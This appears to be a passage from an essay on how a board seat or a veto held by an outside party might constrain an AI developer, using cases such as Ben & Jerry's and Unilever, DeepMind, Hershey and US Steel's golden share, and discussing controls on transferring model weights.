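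Other countries' experience is similar. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reviews a 1991 Finnish reform that raised pay slightly and productivity by more. Finnish companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, and they often settle on sharing information instead of formal power. A 2015 reform in France had similarly modest effects, despite more hostile relations between workers and employers.

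These results suggest that a minority of seats would not get an outside party a much larger share of an AI developer's profits. They provide less evidence about safety decisions, which the studies did not measure. German supervisory boards usually vote unanimously, so owners may sometimes change a proposal to satisfy worker directors before the vote. Most worker directors also work at the company and can see for themselves how it operates, an advantage that an outside party's director would lack.

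### How Ben & Jerry's directors lost their seats

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who lost their fight with Unilever over sales in Israel, had much stronger rights than a single seat would give. They chose their own successors and, under the 2000 merger agreement, held a majority on the ice cream maker's board. They could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief filed jointly with the directors, quotes these terms and credits the board with saving a Vermont factory and resisting cheaper ingredients.

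Unilever kept control over who served as Ben & Jerry's chief executive. The brief alleges that in 2025 a Unilever executive warned Dave Stever, who then held the job, to "limit the board access to management" or risk dismissal. The directors also accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

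In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as a separate company, Magnum. Within days Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve as a Ben & Jerry's director, with a nine-year limit that counted past service. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight board members had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, as Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports.

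The former directors argue that this was in effect a removal. Unilever's side answers that it followed the merger agreement and that the parent company has ultimate authority, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Magnum also alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing both companies for defamation.

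On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the directors' case, ruling that the merger agreement lists all the board's powers and that these "do not include the right to sue" on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

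Corporate lawyers now question whether the structure was built to last, according to Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026). It lasted more than two decades, longer than any leading AI developer has had to keep a similar promise. But the directors lost their seats before a court decided whether Magnum could remove them this way. An outside party negotiating for a seat would therefore want a say in the rules on who can serve and an explicit right to sue in its own name.

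### DeepMind's request and Hershey's cancelled sale

Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board when it bought the British developer DeepMind in 2014, but DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board. DeepMind's founders later sought more autonomy and suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they did not think a single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021 co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account.

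Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research team (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis led the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026).

DeepMind's founders never got the rights they wanted, which shows that even valuable staff may be unable to win formal rights once they have sold the company. The founders would probably have had more bargaining power before the sale, when they could still have refused it. Their case cannot show how well such rights would have held up against Google, since they never had them.

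In the Hershey case, the owner backed down. A charitable trust that funds a boarding school for disadvantaged children controlled about 77% of the votes in the chocolate maker. In July 2002 it emerged that the trustees were looking for a buyer to diversify the trust's investments. Employees, local residents and former pupils protested, though none of these groups had a vote on the sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who supervised the state's charities and was running for governor, asked a court to intervene. A judge temporarily barred the sale on 4 September. On 17 September the trustees voted 10–7 to abandon it, rejecting a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley.

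The protesters got what they wanted without a seat because an official could take the trustees to court. This supports the view that rights need an outside enforcer, but the court's order was only temporary, and the trustees were so divided that public pressure may have mattered as much as the law.

### The US government's share in US Steel

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which has no economic value but carries special rights. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, cut promised investment, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants early. The government can also appoint one independent director.

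That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers there. This might not have counted as closing the plant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that President Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company reversed its decision.

A veto over named actions therefore seems to have changed what a company did within three months of the sale, without the government winning a board vote. The share may not be the only cause, because a steelmaker has many other reasons to avoid a dispute with the government that sets tariffs. Compliance was also easy to monitor, since hundreds of workers know when their plant has no steel to process.

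### One seat out of seven

Suppose an outside party appoints one of seven directors at a Delaware AI developer, and management plans to launch a model that this director considers dangerous.

The director can vote against the launch, if there is a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic usually let executives decide, and the bylaws may not let one director call a special meeting. If all seven directors vote, the outside director decides the result only when the other six split 3–3. If each of the six independently supports the launch with probability *p*, the chance of such a split is

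20*p*³(1 − *p*)³.

On a seven-member board that decides by majority vote, an outside director's vote changes the outcome only when the other six split three to three. If each of the six independently supports a proposal with probability *p*, the chance of an even split is 31% when *p* is 0.5 but only 1.5% when *p* is 0.9. Directors who discuss a decision beforehand are likely to agree even more often. The seat is most valuable on a divided board. If the other six formed two firm groups of three, the outside director would decide every dispute between them.

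The director's duty to the company limits how they can use this vote. A rival's appointee could oppose the launch because the model is dangerous, but not because the delay would help the rival catch up. Confidentiality may stop the director from asking the rival's scientists to check the test results, and security rules may restrict which results the director sees. The other directors may also be able to enlarge the board, and adding four seats would leave the outside party with one vote in eleven.

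The information a director receives is usually more valuable than the director's single vote. A director can question the people who tested an AI model and ask for the full results, which an ordinary outsider could not get. A director with technical expertise might then persuade other board members who would otherwise have relied on management's summary.

But the outside party may learn little, because its director cannot freely pass on what the board knows. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the sale of Whole Earth Brands. The plaintiffs alleged that the chief executive had leaked confidential information to the bidder, his father's company. Taking the allegations as true at that stage, the judge criticised the board for "reckless indifference to its own safeguards against a known leak". A board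 that suspects a rival's appointee of leaking therefore has a strong legal reason to act, for example by setting up a committee without that director to handle matters in which the rival has an interest.

Other restrictions depend on who the outside party is. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, so a rival could not usually put its own chief executive on the board. A foreign government's appointee might not be allowed to see export-controlled technology or classified work. A representative of the public would face fewer of these obstacles, but someone would have to decide who chooses that person. An AI company has no public electorate comparable to the German workers who elect their directors by secret ballot.

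A board seat does not normally include a veto. The outside party would have to negotiate one over a list of decisions, such as a merger or the release of a model above some danger threshold. Preferably, the party itself would hold the veto, rather than its director, through a special share or contract, as the US government does at US Steel. A director who used a veto purely for the outside party's benefit could breach the duty to the company. In the case Mayer Brown described, the investor's employee allegedly breached that duty by blocking urgent financing. A veto over releases would also need a reliable way to tell when a model had crossed the threshold, and the company's own staff run most of the tests.

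Finally, the director can resign and object publicly. If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. The prospect of such a letter could persuade executives to delay a launch, particularly if investors or regulators respected the director. But the director can carry out this threat only once, because doing so means giving up the seat. Confidentiality would also keep the most persuasive details out of the letter, such as how a model broke into a computer system.

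A director who speaks out while staying on the board risks losing the seat. Helen Toner's critical article had led to talk of her leaving OpenAI's board. At Ben & Jerry's, one of the allegations against Mittal was that she "breached confidentiality" by revealing alleged threats to the chief executive, according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). Other shareholders may be able to remove an outside director for serious misconduct, which could include a proven leak, even if a special class of shares elects that director.

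### A veto over transferring the model weights

If the outside party also had a veto over any transfer of the model weights, it would have more power over transfers than Anthropic's Trust, which receives advance notice of some transfers but cannot block them.

With the veto, the director's ordinary vote would matter less, because the company would need the outside party's consent to transfer the weights even if the other six directors favoured it. The party would rely on its director, or on a separate right to notice, to learn of the plan in time. Publicity would help less than it does with a launch, because announcing a transfer after it had happened would not bring the weights back.

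Ben & Jerry's directors had a comparable right over the company's trademark, but Unilever sold the Israeli rights in 2022 without their consent. The directors sued, a judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled that December with the sale still in place. Unlike the buyer of a trademark, who has to use it in public, a company that received model weights could run them secretly in its own data centre.

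A transfer can also be fast. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 2-terabyte file. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in 27 minutes. If the developer limited outgoing data to 10 megabytes per second, the transfer would take 56 hours, or 14 hours if someone first compressed the file to a quarter of its size. A quarterly report to the board would come much too late, so the veto needs technical controls that operate before a copy leaves.

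| What the company might do | Why the veto might not catch it | What someone would have to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a copy to another company | Few people need to know | Every copy's location, and records of outgoing data that staff cannot alter |
| Let a cloud supplier run the model | The company may call this hosting, not a transfer | Who can read the copy and who holds its encryption keys |
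| Send a slightly altered version | The file no longer matches the original | How the company made each version from earlier ones |
| Use the model's answers to train another company's model | The weights never leave | Contracts with that company, and the number and type of requests it makes |
| Sell the whole company | The weights stay in place but have a new owner | Who owns and controls the company's shares |

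The contract would have to state which of these count as transfers. If it covered every move to another company's computers, the outside party could interfere with ordinary operations, because Anthropic already runs Claude in several suppliers' data centres. If it exempted hosting, a supplier that could read the weights might have everything it needed to run the model itself.

The developer could also encrypt the weights so that nobody could read an exported copy without a second key held by the outside party. This is stronger than a promise, but the developer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and employees with enough access might copy them then. An inspector would need to check the computers that run the model as well as the official export procedure.

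Inspection creates a security risk because a list of every copy of the model and how each is protected would be very useful to a thief. Sharing it with a rival or foreign government would be especially risky. An independent inspector acceptable to both sides could examine the records and tell the outside party only whether the company had complied. The contract would have to guarantee the inspector's access, pay and protection from dismissal, because a company that could replace the inspector at will could weaken the outside party's veto.

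The outside party would need an explicit right to ask a court for an immediate order, and the company should not be able to cancel the veto by changing its bylaws or removing the director. Even then, the veto could only stop others from getting the weights. It would not let the outside party use the model, see its successor or share in the profits. A rival that fears being left behind would get more from a licence like Microsoft's, which does not depend on a board seat.
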